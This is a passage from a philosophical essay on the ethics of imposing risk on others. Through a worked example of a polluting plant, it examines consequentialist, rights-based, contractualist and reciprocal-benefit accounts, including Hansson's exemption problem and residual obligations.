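A consequentialist can still reply that the analyst left something out of the sum, and describe the outcomes more fully, as with the carelessly thrown brick. Smith, for instance, counts the act as part of the outcome, so "a volunteer dies" and "a man dies after his employer forces him into the machine-room" can have different values. A consequentialist can also count unfair exposure to risk as bad in itself.

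This method can reproduce any of Hansson's verdicts if there is enough freedom to choose the values. It gives his verdict on concentrated risk if the unfairness to the one person counts as slightly worse than a tenth of a death. In the gas leak, the unfairness to the repairman must count as worse than 9.1 deaths. For the plant, the penalty for unfairness has to be set in euros. If the filter would remove all the unfairness, it is worth installing when the penalty is more than €1,275 a year per neighbour. That figure is the filter's cost minus the value of the lives it saves, divided by the 2,000 neighbours. The method would forbid the plant altogether only if the penalty were more than €9,750 per neighbour.

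This reply answers the objections about fairness and consent, in the sense that the sum no longer contradicts them. But, as with the brick, the moral judgement has to come first, and the official cannot use decision theory to determine whether €1,275 is too much or too little. Any finite penalty can also be outweighed if enough people benefit. If the plant served two million citizens instead of one million, the penalty needed to forbid it would rise to €19,750 per neighbour, even though the neighbours' own situation would be the same.

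Someone who finds that intolerable might make the penalty for a death infinite, so that no number of small benefits could outweigh it. Smith shows why this fails. In Smith's example, a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. She should obviously use the safest one. But an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so all three medicines come out equally bad and the rule permits any of them. The filter would be pointless for the same reason, since a risk of 1 in 200,000 would be as bad as a risk of 1 in 20,000.

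*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a problem for the many believers in absolute duties who think that good consequences can justify a small risk of breaking such a duty but never a large one. If some amount of good outweighs the small risk, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh the large risk. Barrington's theory gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts. Smith's solution measures different kinds of value on separate scales and allows people to ignore certain very small risks.

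These theories weaken the complaint that decision theory cannot represent strong moral protections. They don't establish who should have those protections, and Smith says he isn't arguing that some things take priority over others in this way. An official who refuses to trade the neighbours' lives for €20 per person could use his framework to state her position consistently, but she would still need a reason for holding it.

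## Why absolute rights and universal agreement do not settle it either

An official who refuses to trade the neighbours' lives for €20 per citizen could argue that the neighbours have a right not to be killed, or that nobody asked for their consent. Either reason protects each neighbour, however many other people benefit. If the managers knew that next year's emissions would kill one particular woman, her right to life would forbid them to go ahead, and so would her refusal. But they know only that she has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying, and it is much less clear what her right forbids then, or whether her refusal should stop them.

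### How slight a probability violates a right?

Robert Nozick thought of natural rights as a boundary around each person. Killing someone obviously crosses that boundary, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asked how small a chance of killing her is enough to violate her rights.

The strictest answer is that any probability of harm is enough to violate a right. If B has a right that A not kill her, she also has a right that A do nothing that makes killing her more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that A could then not drive a car in the town where B lives. Nobody could drive an ambulance there either, since it endangers everyone along the road. A right against risk therefore seems to forbid ordinary activities that almost everyone accepts, which is known as the *paralysis problem*.

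The obvious alternative is to limit the probability of harm that people may impose on others. In the driving example in *Risk Ethics*, a 1 in 10 probability of running over a pedestrian is unacceptable and a 1 in 1 billion probability is acceptable, so the limit would lie somewhere between them. Nozick considered lowering the permitted probability for more severe harms, so that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to that person reaches a fixed value, but that value would still have to be chosen.

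One candidate is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so this harm is very small indeed. If it is the theft of one cent, and a death counts as €5 million, the highest permitted probability of killing someone is

$$\frac{0.01}{5{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{500{,}000{,}000}.$$

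McCarthy's imagined Sunday drive, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk on Jones, exceeds this limit by a factor of 500. The plant exceeds it by a factor of 25,000, or 2,500 with the filter. A pin may be worth less than a cent, which would lower the limit further. To permit the drive, a defender of natural rights would have to allow at least €5 of expected harm to Jones while holding that nobody may take a cent from him.

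Perhaps a tiny theft and a tiny risk should be treated differently, since a thief who takes a cent causes a loss and a driver who passes Jones's house without incident does not. Hansson grants that a moral theory need not treat a slight probability of a large harm in the same way as a slight harm, but he thinks the comparison is still relevant. Traditional rights theories protect people uncompromisingly against losses that others inflict on them, so they can't dismiss a theft as too small to matter. For the same reason, they have no principled way to dismiss a probability as too small. Somebody could still choose a limit, as regulators do, but they would have to base it on something other than the theory.

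Hansson seems right about this, and it doesn't help his opponents much to insist that risks differ from thefts. If the driver is innocent because he takes nothing, then so is a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim when the gun doesn't fire. The difference supports the claim that no pure risk imposition violates anyone's rights, but it gives no reason to draw the line at one in a million or at any other probability between zero and one.

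### What goes wrong with any limit

Suppose an authority simply declares that nobody may expose another person to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000. The plant exceeds this limit and the filter would bring it under, so the rule seems sensible in this case.

But the company could build a taller chimney instead. If the chimney spread the same pollution over 20,000 people and expected deaths stayed at 0.1 a year, each person would face a risk of 1 in 200,000, the same as with the filter, but no lives would be saved. A much dirtier plant that exposed all 1,000,000 citizens to that risk would kill five people a year on average and still respect everyone's rights.

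According to *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description, Dennis McKerlie objected that rights theories would recommend spreading risks so thinly that nobody's own risk is large enough to count. Giving the exposed people a right as a group might prevent this, but it fits badly with a theory that is supposed to protect individuals. Judith Thomson objected that the limit would be vague and that accepting rights against risk would create a troublesome number of rights.

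A limit on probability also takes no account of why someone imposes a risk. Nozick observed that mining or running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette with a suitable number of chambers. A society might allow the trains but forbid the roulette because only the trains are valuable enough. *Risk Ethics* likewise calls it implausible to separate acceptable from unacceptable probabilities without considering the benefits. But considering them is awkward for a believer in absolute rights, because such rights were attractive precisely for holding regardless of what other people would gain by infringing them.

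### The same difficulty for duties

A theory based on duties has no better way to choose the number. The duty not to kill should cover acts that are very likely to kill someone, but it can't cover every act that raises someone's risk of death by a minuscule amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deciding where the duty stops seems to require an appeal to probabilities or benefits, which a theory of duties has no means of weighing.

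*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) examines how duties that are supposed to hold whatever the consequences could apply under uncertainty. One example is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts are never completely certain that a defendant is guilty. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts must never punish anyone. If the duty applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies, and a court could punish a man who was 99% likely to be innocent if enough good came of it.

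Suppose, then, that courts may punish people whose probability of innocence is just under 1%. Each conviction is permissible by itself. But if courts convict 10,000 people on evidence that strong, they will punish nearly a hundred innocent people, and whoever set up the system could have known it. Huemer argues more generally that two acts can each fall just below a limit but exceed it together. Each act is then permissible whether or not the person does the other, yet doing both is forbidden.

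The plant's owners could exploit this by dividing it into ten small plants, each imposing a risk of 1 in 200,000. The unit of time also matters, because 1 in 20,000 a year is only about 1 in 7 million a day. An authority could instead limit the total risk from everything a person or company does, but then a man who had used up his allowance on Sunday drives might have to refuse to take his neighbour to hospital. Such a limit would also not stop ten separate companies from polluting the same street while each stayed within its allowance.

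Some absolutists respond by limiting the duty to intentional harm. A military pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but he can know that he isn't trying to kill any. A duty never to harm the innocent intentionally could therefore be absolute without stopping everyone from driving. Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain of their own intentions, but he thinks a more serious problem is that the duty gives no clear answer when someone intentionally harms a person who is only probably guilty, as courts do. The duty also gives the neighbours no protection, because the managers don't intend to harm them.

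Paralysis may threaten even without a separate duty about risk. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) note that many everyday actions have major but unforeseeable long-run effects. A short car journey, for example, delays other drivers, and the delays could eventually determine who is standing at a junction when a lorry fails to stop. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that, given such effects, the usual constraints on doing harm imply that people should try to do as little as possible, a conclusion they regard as absurd.

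### Asking everyone

If no limit on probability works, the exposed people could decide instead. Contract theories derive moral principles from an agreement among everyone concerned. They extend easily to risk, where an act that endangers people is permissible if they all agree to it. This rule needs no probability limit, and it would give the neighbours a say, which they now lack.

It would also give everybody else a veto. In Hansson's example, you could stop me driving in your town, and I could stop you heating your house with coal, because the smoke affects my health. We would block each other until hardly anyone could do anything, in what he calls "a society of stalemates". *Risk Ethics* adds that it would be virtually impossible to find a site for any industry whose emissions might disturb neighbours, even if everyone needed its products.

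Bargaining may not secure every neighbour's agreement, even though the plant's benefits far exceed their losses. Each of the 2,000 neighbours is €230 a year worse off in expectation because of the plant, so €460,000 a year would compensate them all, and the plant produces €20 million a year in benefits. But every neighbour could hold out for a large share of the surplus, and a single neighbour who refused to sell at any price would end the negotiations.

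Bargaining also requires knowing whom to bargain with. Nozick describes cases in which somebody will certainly be a victim but nobody can find out who, and others in which identifying the victim would require a very expensive survey of the whole population. A driver would have to reach an agreement with every pedestrian he might meet.

A veto doesn't even guarantee safety, because doing nothing can be dangerous too. If one neighbour refused to let lorries bring the filter's parts down her street, the other 1,999 would have to go on living with ten times the risk.

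Perhaps people should agree to a general system rather than to each act. Charles Fried suggested that people would be willing to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since they would prefer this to a system that forbade all such risks. Each person accepts some danger from others and in return gains the freedom to pursue activities that endanger others. Nozick, who discusses the proposal, thought it fair in outline but not in detail. A child who dies in a road accident has had no benefit comparable to the driver's, and it hardly helps that the driver faced the same danger in childhood. Fried's suggestion also concerns what people would accept if asked, and nobody has asked them.

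### What people would agree to

Hypothetical agreement avoids the veto because the people who make it are imaginary. In the best-known version, they choose the arrangements of a future society without knowing what position they will have in it. John Rawls argued that they would follow a *maximin* rule, choosing the society whose worst position is as good as possible. His argument depends on their knowing nothing about the probability of ending up in any position.

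The economist John Harsanyi, who had discussed the problem earlier, assumed instead that the participants know the probabilities. If a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each participant assumes a 20% chance of becoming one. They would then choose the society with the highest expected utility.

On Harsanyi's assumptions, a person who didn't know where she would live would have a 0.2% chance of being one of the plant's neighbours. She could expect €20 in benefits and 0.002 × €250 = €0.50 in harm, so she would approve the plant. She would reject the filter, which would cost her €3 and reduce her expected harm by only €0.45. Her figures are the analyst's totals divided by a million, so she would reach the same verdicts as the analyst.

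Maximin gives a different answer, which depends on what counts as a position. If the worst position is that of a neighbour, the plant should close, because even with the filter, a neighbour who paid her €3 share would be €8 a year worse off than without the plant. If the worst position is that of a neighbour who dies from the pollution, the filter isn't worth having, because the worst that can happen is the same with or without it. Rawls, however, meant the rule for choosing a whole social order, not for judging a single plant.

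Hansson rejects both versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy because uncertainty about one's own social position is quite different from the risks of real life. This dismisses the thought experiment too quickly. Rawls and Harsanyi offered it as a way to make a choice impartial, not as a model of accidents or pollution. Partiality is a large part of the problem with the plant, since the people who decide about it live somewhere else. Someone who didn't know where she lived couldn't favour people at a safe distance.

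The dismissal is fairer for the risk that remains. Even a person who knew she would be a neighbour would have to decide how bad it is to live with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of being killed. Forgetting who she is does not help her with that decision, which is another instance of the mixture appraisal problem.

Hansson argues more convincingly in his 2004 article that the participants would not all accept the same rule for decisions under risk. If some follow Rawls and others Harsanyi, they may never agree about the plant. If they agree because they all follow the same rule, that rule settles the matter without the contract.

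A follower of Rawls could answer that maximin is the right rule for people who know none of the probabilities. But anyone can find out that 2,000 people in a million live near the plant, and hiding this from the participants changes the verdict, so there must be a moral reason for hiding it. Later contractualists mostly avoid this difficulty by asking what each person could reasonably reject.

### A right that can be overridden

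Work from Stockholm University traces Nozick's difficulty to the assumptions that nobody may ever infringe a right and that a right against a risk of harm is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Together they make a one-in-a-million risk of killing Jones as strictly forbidden as killing him. Requiring actual consent has a similar fault, because one person's refusal blocks the act whether she objects to a revolver at her head or to a passing car.

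A usable right against risk must therefore be defeasible, meaning that a refusal counts as a reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. Giving up absolute rights may not be enough, though. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems too with the proposal that people may sometimes infringe rights but always owe compensation when they do. It concludes that without an adequate account of the morally relevant limit, the problem of paralysis seems to make the right untenable.

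It may also be a mistake to look for a limit at all. In a footnote, Nozick suggests that if we start from a continuous scale of probabilities, almost any line we draw will look arbitrary. A theory that starts from other kinds of considerations might forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. Smith has since tried something like this by distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be.

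## The defeasible right not to be exposed to risk

Almost everyone accepts that nobody may damage another person's health or property without a very good reason. This is the *no-damage principle*. Hansson starts from its counterpart for risk, the *no-risk principle*, which holds that nobody may expose another person to a risk of such damage. To avoid the paralysis problem, he treats the right not to be exposed to risk as defeasible.

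Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, explains why the no-damage principle leads to the no-risk principle. Suppose that a toxin will make a quarter of the people who breathe it severely ill, and that nobody can tell beforehand who they are. Whoever releases it has a duty not to poison anyone. He risks breaking this duty to each person he exposes, because he can't rule out that the person is susceptible. If the duty allowed him to take that risk, it would protect people only from harms that somebody is certain to cause, and few harms are certain beforehand.

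Endangering people is not the same as harming them, though. People also have a right to freedom, and a flat ban on endangering others would take away most of it. Steigleder therefore combines two principles. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. A believer in rights can then explain why the right against risk is defeasible without bringing in a probability limit from outside her theory, although she still has to say which reasons are sufficient.

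### The exemption problem

Although people infringe this right every time they drive, it matters because it changes who has to justify what to whom. The plant's managers have to show, for each neighbour, why they may run the plant, instead of the neighbours having to show that it is dangerous enough to stop. As Hansson explains, a risk analyst only has to give sufficient reasons for accepting a risk as such, without considering who bears it, but someone who respects the right has to give sufficient reasons why he may expose a particular person to it.

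The plant easily passes a cost-benefit analysis, but nearly all of the benefit goes to people who live elsewhere. Their benefit gives the neighbour no reason to accept the risk. On Hansson's view, a net benefit to others is never enough by itself to override her right not to be exposed to risk.

Everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed by other people's actions to a risk of negative impact, such as damage to their health or property. The *exemption problem* is to determine the conditions under which this right is overridden, so that one person is allowed to expose another to risk.

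The wording excludes dangers that nobody imposes, such as lightning, and dangers that people choose for themselves, such as climbing. Hansson replaces the mixture appraisal problem with the exemption problem, and describes the change as a move from the noun "risk" to the verb "to risk". In arguments about nuclear power, supporters stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to the act of risking a calamity, however improbable. Even if the probability is very small, supporters still need to show what entitles them to take that chance with other people's lives. Hansson's solution is, roughly, a fair exchange of risks that benefits each person who bears them.

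### Whether a pure risk imposition wrongs anyone

The victim of a pure risk imposition may never learn of the danger, so it is fair to ask what she has to complain about. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder reports, denied that she has been harmed. Suppose that about 25% of men who breathe a certain amount of a toxin at work develop a severe respiratory disease. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the bodily traits that allow the toxin to make him ill or lacks them, and a man who lacks them breathes the same air unharmed. The 25% describes the group, and people say that each man runs a 25% risk only because they don't know who has the traits.

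Claire Finkelstein takes the opposite view and distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". In an example that Steigleder adapts from her, an airline lets a full plane take off despite technical defects that could cause an engine to fail. This makes each passenger more likely to die, and Steigleder thinks it makes sense to call that a harm already. Perry later qualified his view after considering work by Peter Railton. A toxin might leave a hidden change in everyone's body that makes them ill only if something else happens later. People with this change are more vulnerable than before, even if they never fall ill. It is harder to say what a passenger has lost if the plane lands safely and nobody ever discovers the defects.

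John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks aren't harms, but thinks the exposed person still loses some of her safe options. If someone hides traps two metres to a man's left, five metres to his right and five metres ahead, he may happen to walk between them, but he has fewer safe ways to go than before. Similarly, if every red car of a certain model explodes, a buyer has lost the safe option of choosing a red one, whether or not he knows it. Oberdiek thinks people's interest in autonomy is strong enough to give others a duty not to narrow their options in this way.

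Steigleder has two objections. First, a worker who isn't susceptible to the toxin loses no safe option, because the whole factory is as safe for him as before. Second, some restrictions on people's movements are harmless. When workmen dig up a pavement and secure the holes, pedestrians have to walk round them, but this doesn't seem to infringe anyone's rights. Oberdiek could answer that the workmen infringe a right permissibly. However, a hidden trap is obviously worse than a high wall that closes off the same path, because somebody could fall into the trap. So the danger of harm matters more than the lost path.

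A research project at Stockholm University raises another difficulty for Finkelstein and Oberdiek. It's unclear how strong the rights against risk they propose are. If any loss of welfare or autonomy counts equally, driving is as hard to justify as Russian roulette, and the paralysis problem returns. If the right gets stronger as the harm becomes more probable or more severe, its strength depends on the possible harm after all.

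Perry thought that imposing a risk could wrong someone without harming her, because people's primary interest in not suffering harm gives them a secondary interest in others not endangering them. Oberdiek doubts that this secondary interest is strong enough to put other people under a duty. Steigleder asks how the toxin could threaten the rights of a worker who was never susceptible to it.

His own derivation avoids this question, because it is based on what the person releasing the toxin could know. For all he knew, he was poisoning each of the workers, and he released it anyway. This wronged all of them, including those who turned out to be immune. You can wrong a person without leaving her any worse off, as when you walk through her house while she is out and leave everything as it was. His derivation seems to give the best account of pure risk impositions, and it doesn't depend on whether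 risk is a harm.

### Thomson's doubts and McCarthy's defence

Even if imposing a risk sometimes wrongs people, it doesn't follow that every risk imposition infringes a right. Driving past someone, which imposes a one in ten million risk of death on her, seems to have little moral significance, and Judith Thomson thought a theory of rights should preferably not count it as an infringement. She also considered a right against high risks only, but rejected that too.

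McCarthy accepts the consequence that Thomson wanted to avoid, using her idea that a person may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. If expected harm measures the burden of a risk, then the greater the expected harm, the more good is needed to justify imposing the risk. Ordinary driving needs very little good to justify it. Speeding needs much more, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent is so burdensome that normally no amount of good is enough.

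Because McCarthy uses a sliding scale, he sees no need for a line between high and low risks, and he gives an example in which drawing one leads to a bad result. A man wants to dispose of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will die. If only risks of 1 in 100,000 or more count as high, using the pond infringes a right but using the river doesn't, although the river is far more dangerous overall. If every risk counts, using the river infringes a million rights. McCarthy admits that nobody has a clear theory of how the rights of many people add up, but there must at least be some rights to add.

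The right also helps to explain the moral significance of consent, defensive force and compensation. According to McCarthy, a researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation, but not an unwilling person, because the volunteer has consented to what would otherwise infringe her right. People may also use proportionate force to stop somebody from imposing certain risks on them, but not to stop him from being rude, however wrong that is, because rudeness infringes no right. McCarthy adds a similar argument from duties to compensate.

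McCarthy's right may protect the plant's neighbours less than Hansson's does, because it lets benefits to other people count, and the plant's total benefit is forty times its expected harm. But McCarthy leaves open whether at least one person must also gain more than the right's holder loses. The plant would fail this condition, because nobody gains more than €20 a year from it, leaving aside what the managers earn, while each neighbour bears €250 of expected harm. Whether the neighbours have much protection therefore depends on whether the condition applies.

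Measuring the burden by expected harm also gives a cautious neighbour and a reckless one equally strong rights. The Stockholm University project plans to argue that this is a mistake, since rights protect people's interests and some people care more about their safety than others. It would use a person's attitude to risk as a guide to how much she values what the right protects. This would take her own view of the danger seriously, but it could penalise the poor. A family that rents a house beside the plant because it can't afford to live elsewhere may look indifferent to the risk.

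### Smith's objections

Smith uses "the Risk Thesis" for the claim that people have a right against every risk of harm. His worry about toast doesn't assume that rights are absolute, since someone who thinks rights can be outweighed can still hold that a small pleasure never outweighs one. McCarthy has a fair reply. The chance that making toast kills a neighbour is perhaps one in a billion, and if a death counts as €5 million, the expected harm is half a cent, so it isn't surprising that breakfast is worth more. If it still sounds wrong to speak of a right here, this may be a remnant of the idea that rights are absolute, as McCarthy suggests about trivial infringements in general.

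Smith's other objection is harder to answer. With enough empty revolvers to choose from, Russian roulette can be as unlikely to kill as making toast, yet nobody may play it on an innocent person for fun. The example of the man who plays it in return for toast, with no bad intention, already casts doubt on McCarthy's appeal to intention. Smith then reverses the example with a man who doesn't want any toast but switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death on his neighbour. He is malicious, but the neighbour may not break his fingers, or even smash the toaster, to stop him, and it would be cruel to punish him. So the presence or absence of a bad intention doesn't explain the moral difference between playing roulette and making toast.

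Smith proposes that the relevant difference is how abnormal the harm would be. However many revolvers there are, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and it is as normal for it to be in the one that kills the victim as in any other, so his death would need no special explanation. A fatal toaster fire would need one, such as faulty wiring, something flammable nearby and an owner who has gone out. Smith ranks possible courses of events by how abnormal they are, starting from zero for the most normal, and suggests that an act infringes a person's right when the harm to her would be less abnormal than some threshold. On this view, roulette infringes a right and making toast doesn't. Spreading a danger among many people doesn't stop an act from infringing a right, because if it would be normal for somebody in the group to die, there must be at least one member whose death would be normal.

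On this account, whether the plant infringes its neighbours' rights depends on how it would cause their deaths. Suppose that its everyday emissions cause cancer in anyone who is susceptible. A neighbour's death would then need little more explanation than a death at Russian roulette. The plant infringes her right even with the filter, because the filter makes such deaths less likely but not more abnormal. Now suppose that the same 1 in 20,000 risk of death comes entirely from an explosion that could happen only if three safety systems failed together. Her death would then be highly abnormal, and the plant might not infringe any of her rights.

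She could reasonably want protection from both dangers. Smith allows that people might also have a right against high probabilities of harm, but then we would again have to say which probabilities are high. For someone judging a real case, it seems better to keep McCarthy's broad right and to demand stronger reasons for a risk when the harm would be a normal result of the act. This view accounts for the roulette case and still covers the explosion.

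### Objective chance or available evidence

All these arguments rely on a probability, and it matters whether that probability is a fact about the world or depends on the available evidence. Steigleder describes two men who enter a room and find a pistol on the table. Neither knows whether it is loaded. One picks it up on a whim, aims at the other and pulls the trigger. Nothing happens, and he then finds the magazine empty. Objectively, he could not have shot anybody. But he had to assume that the pistol might be loaded, so he should not have pulled the trigger. Steigleder concludes that the right against risk protects people from dangers that one must reasonably assume beforehand.

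An objective right would protect very little if Perry is right about determinism. Each neighbour's chance of dying from next year's emissions would be either zero or one, so the managers would infringe only the rights of the people the plant was going to kill. In most years, it would kill nobody. A pure risk imposition would therefore never infringe a right. One could instead treat objective chance as a frequency, but the frequency depends on which group is chosen. It might be 1 death in 20,000 among all the neighbours, 1 in 2,000 among those with asthma and almost zero among the rest.

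Smith also prefers to understand the probability as evidential. Thomson was less sure that what a person ought to do depends on what he can know. If someone gives a patient a poisonous pill, thinking it is medicine, and the pill is deadly, we might say that he ought not to have given it, whatever he believed. Steigleder answers that we would then be using knowledge that the giver didn't have.

The standard has to include what the managers could reasonably have found out, not only what they believed. Otherwise they could avoid infringing anyone's rights by never measuring the emissions. Hansson asks, without answering, whether a person can be said to risk an outcome when he has no means of knowing that he contributes to it. On the evidential view, managers who released a pollutant before anybody could have discovered its effects did not infringe the right against risk. They may still have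 harmed people, and whether they owe those people anything is a separate question.

People can also have different evidence about the same act. Suppose that a bystander emptied the pistol an hour earlier. The man who pulls the trigger still wrongs the other man, because he doesn't know this. But the bystander knows it, and would have no excuse for shooting the first man to prevent a murder. So the wrong depends on the evidence available to the person who imposes the risk, but the use of force must be judged at least partly by the evidence of the person who uses it.

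### What the person who imposes a risk still owes

According to Hansson, a sufficient justification overrides the right but doesn't cancel it altogether. If it did, the managers could treat the neighbours from then on as people with no claim on them. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, use the term *residual obligations* for duties that remain after a justified infringement, and they distinguish five main types. In the plant case, the managers might owe the neighbours the following:

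- *To compensate:* at least the €230 a year that the plant costs each neighbour in expectation.
- *To communicate:* an honest account of the emissions and of the 1 in 20,000 figure, including how uncertain it is.
- *To improve:* a continuing effort to reduce the danger.
- *To search for knowledge:* measurements and health studies that could show that the estimate is wrong, even if the result would embarrass the company.
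- *To have an appropriate attitude:* a recognition that the neighbours are bearing something for other people's benefit, and that their complaints aren't just an obstacle.

Payment meets only one of these obligations. A company that sent each neighbour a yearly cheque but refused to measure its emissions would still be failing in its obligations.

The word "residual" suggests that these duties arise only after somebody has decided that the risk is permissible. But Hansson and Peterson hold that conscientiously fulfilling them is an essential part of what makes it acceptable to expose others to risk. The two claims are compatible if whoever wants to impose the risk must commit to these duties beforehand. An official could refuse a licence to a company that had no intention of informing anyone about the risk, and could withdraw the licence if the company broke its promises.

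Peterson and Hansson (2004) apply the same five types to disputes over where to build industrial plants. They argue that residual obligations can partly resolve the conflict between a resident's right not to bear involuntary risks and a company's right to build. The resolution is only partial because the neighbours and the managers could agree on all five duties and still disagree about how much each one requires. For instance, the plant's filter fails a cost-benefit analysis, but a duty to improve might require the managers to install it anyway, or only to look for cheaper ways of cutting the emissions and to reconsider the filter when its price falls.

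## The test of reciprocal benefit

The plant's managers could promise to meet all five residual obligations and still have no right to run the plant, because someone must first justify exposing the neighbours to risk. According to Hansson, exposing a person to risk is justified if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He develops this condition in his 2004 article by starting with a much simpler rule and revising it each time it gives a bad result in a particular case.

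### From direct exchange to a social system

Under Hansson's first rule, the collectivist principle, a benefit to anyone can outweigh the risk, so the plant passes. He therefore tries the individualist principle, which counts only the exposed person's own benefit. The plant fails this test, but so does almost everything else. Strangers who drive through Stockholm, for example, make a resident slightly less safe without benefiting her.

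Suppose a town has 50,000 drivers, and each one's driving causes every other resident one cent of expected harm a year. Each driver then bears about €500 of expected harm a year from the others. If permission to drive is worth €3,000 a year to each driver, each is about €2,500 a year better off than if nobody drove. Anyone who judges one driver at a time will miss this gain, because they will see only that each other resident loses a cent and gets nothing in return.

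The next version therefore allows a person to be exposed to a risk if several people bear the same risk as part of a system, and her benefits from the whole system outweigh her risk. For example, you may drive past my house because I am also allowed to drive past yours.

This rule is still too strict, because it allows people to "exchange apples for apples, but not apples for pears". Suppose a man drives to work and heats his house with electricity, while his neighbour has no car but heats with a wood stove. Each might gladly accept the other's fumes in return for being allowed to produce his own, but the rule forbids this exchange because exhaust and wood smoke are different risks.

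Hansson makes the same point with two factories. You live near one that makes a product you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory makes something you do use, and one of its neighbours uses the product made near you. Each of you bears a small risk that benefits the other, though you may never meet. The exchange can also involve more people, as when Ann bears a risk for Ben, Ben for Carla, and Carla for Ann.

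To allow such exchanges, Hansson requires only that the exposure be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The risks no longer have to be alike, but gains to other people still cannot make up for a loss to her.

Hansson imagines a society in which the upper class is protected while the lower class does the dangerous work. The upper class benefits greatly, but the lower class is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The rule still permits this system because everyone gains something. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that a person who bears risks can demand a fair share of the advantages.

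It is less clear what follows when a risk fails this test. In 2004, Hansson wrote that nobody should be exposed to a risk *unless* it meets the condition, which makes the condition necessary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that exposure can be regarded as acceptable *if* it meets the condition, and presents this as part of a solution to the exemption problem. A plant that fails the test is impermissible on the 2004 wording, but could still be justified in another way on the later one. The later wording seems more defensible, because an ambulance may surely drive past a hermit who gets nothing from society, even though no exchange with him justifies the danger.

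### What counts as equitable

An equitable system doesn't have to expose everyone to the same risk. Roofers can reasonably run more risk than librarians if they get enough in return and had other jobs to choose from. Hansson gives no formula for a fair share. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that we could require the system to have mechanisms that eliminate or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. Such mechanisms matter because the same exposure can harm some people more than others and benefit them less. A man with a lung disease may suffer more from a factory's smoke than his neighbours do, and be unable to take a job there.

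Viscusi, in *Risk Equity*, defines equity differently, as spending the same amount to save a life in every area of policy. He argues that this would save more lives and help minorities whom inefficient, politically motivated policies now disadvantage. By this standard, it would clearly be inequitable for a government to spend ten times as much to protect a life in a rich suburb as in a poor one.

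On Viscusi's view, the plant's filter is a bad use of money, because it costs about €33 million for each death it prevents. If other safety measures could save a life for €5 million, the same money would save nearly seven times as many lives. This is a serious objection to buying the filter. But the lives saved might all be in other towns, and the neighbours would still bear the plant's whole risk for a small share of its benefits. Equal spending per life gives every life the same weight, but it doesn't prevent a few people from bearing risks mainly for the benefit of others.

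Hansson's 2013 criteria, which Rogers and colleagues applied to medicine, require only that a practice persistently seek justice, not that it already be equitable. He presumably weakened the condition because no existing society is fully just, so a rule that required full justice would currently forbid driving everywhere. But a company might meet the weaker condition by holding yearly meetings about fairness without changing anything. It seems reasonable to require evidence that the practice has become fairer, or that those who run it correct injustices when people point them out.

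The same criteria entitle each exposed person to as much influence as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits. This rules out a veto for each neighbour, because 2,000 vetoes would probably close the plant. But if the neighbours could elect a member of the licensing board without forcing the plant to close, the managers can't deny them that influence, even if they deny it to all of them equally.

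The condition also forbids special favours. Suppose a well-connected neighbour persuades the managers to release the worst fumes only when the wind blows away from her street. The other streets can't all have the same arrangement, because the wind always blows towards somebody. She therefore has more influence than everyone in her position could have at the same time.

Influence matters even if the benefits are already fair. A generous manager who decided everything alone might treat the neighbours very well, but they would have no protection if his successor were less generous. The neighbours may also know things that he doesn't, such as that children play beside the outlet pipe.

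### One plant and thirteen plants

A single plant fails the test because it gives each neighbour €20 a year and exposes her to €250 of expected harm. Now suppose thirteen such plants stand beside thirteen different towns, and each gives every citizen €20. A neighbour of any one plant receives 13 × €20 = €260 and still bears only €250 of expected harm, so she gains €10 overall. With twelve plants, she would lose €10 overall.

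If all thirteen plants stand beside the same town, each neighbour receives the same €260 but bears 13 × €250 = €3,250 of expected harm. In both cases, the total harm is 1.3 expected deaths a year and the total benefit is €260 million. An analyst who looks only at totals has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

In the following table, the citizens share the cost of any filters equally, at €3 each per plant:

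| Arrangement | Yearly result for each neighbour | Yearly result for each other citizen |
|---|---:|---:|
| One plant | −€230 | €20 |
| Thirteen plants beside one town | −€2,990 | €260 |
| Thirteen plants beside thirteen towns | €10 | €260 |
| The same thirteen plants with filters | €196 | €221 |

Hansson's criterion explains well why spreading thirteen risks across thirteen towns differs from placing them all in one. When the risks are spread, each town bears a risk for the others and gets something back. If one town bears all thirteen, the rest of the country uses it without bearing any of these risks in return.

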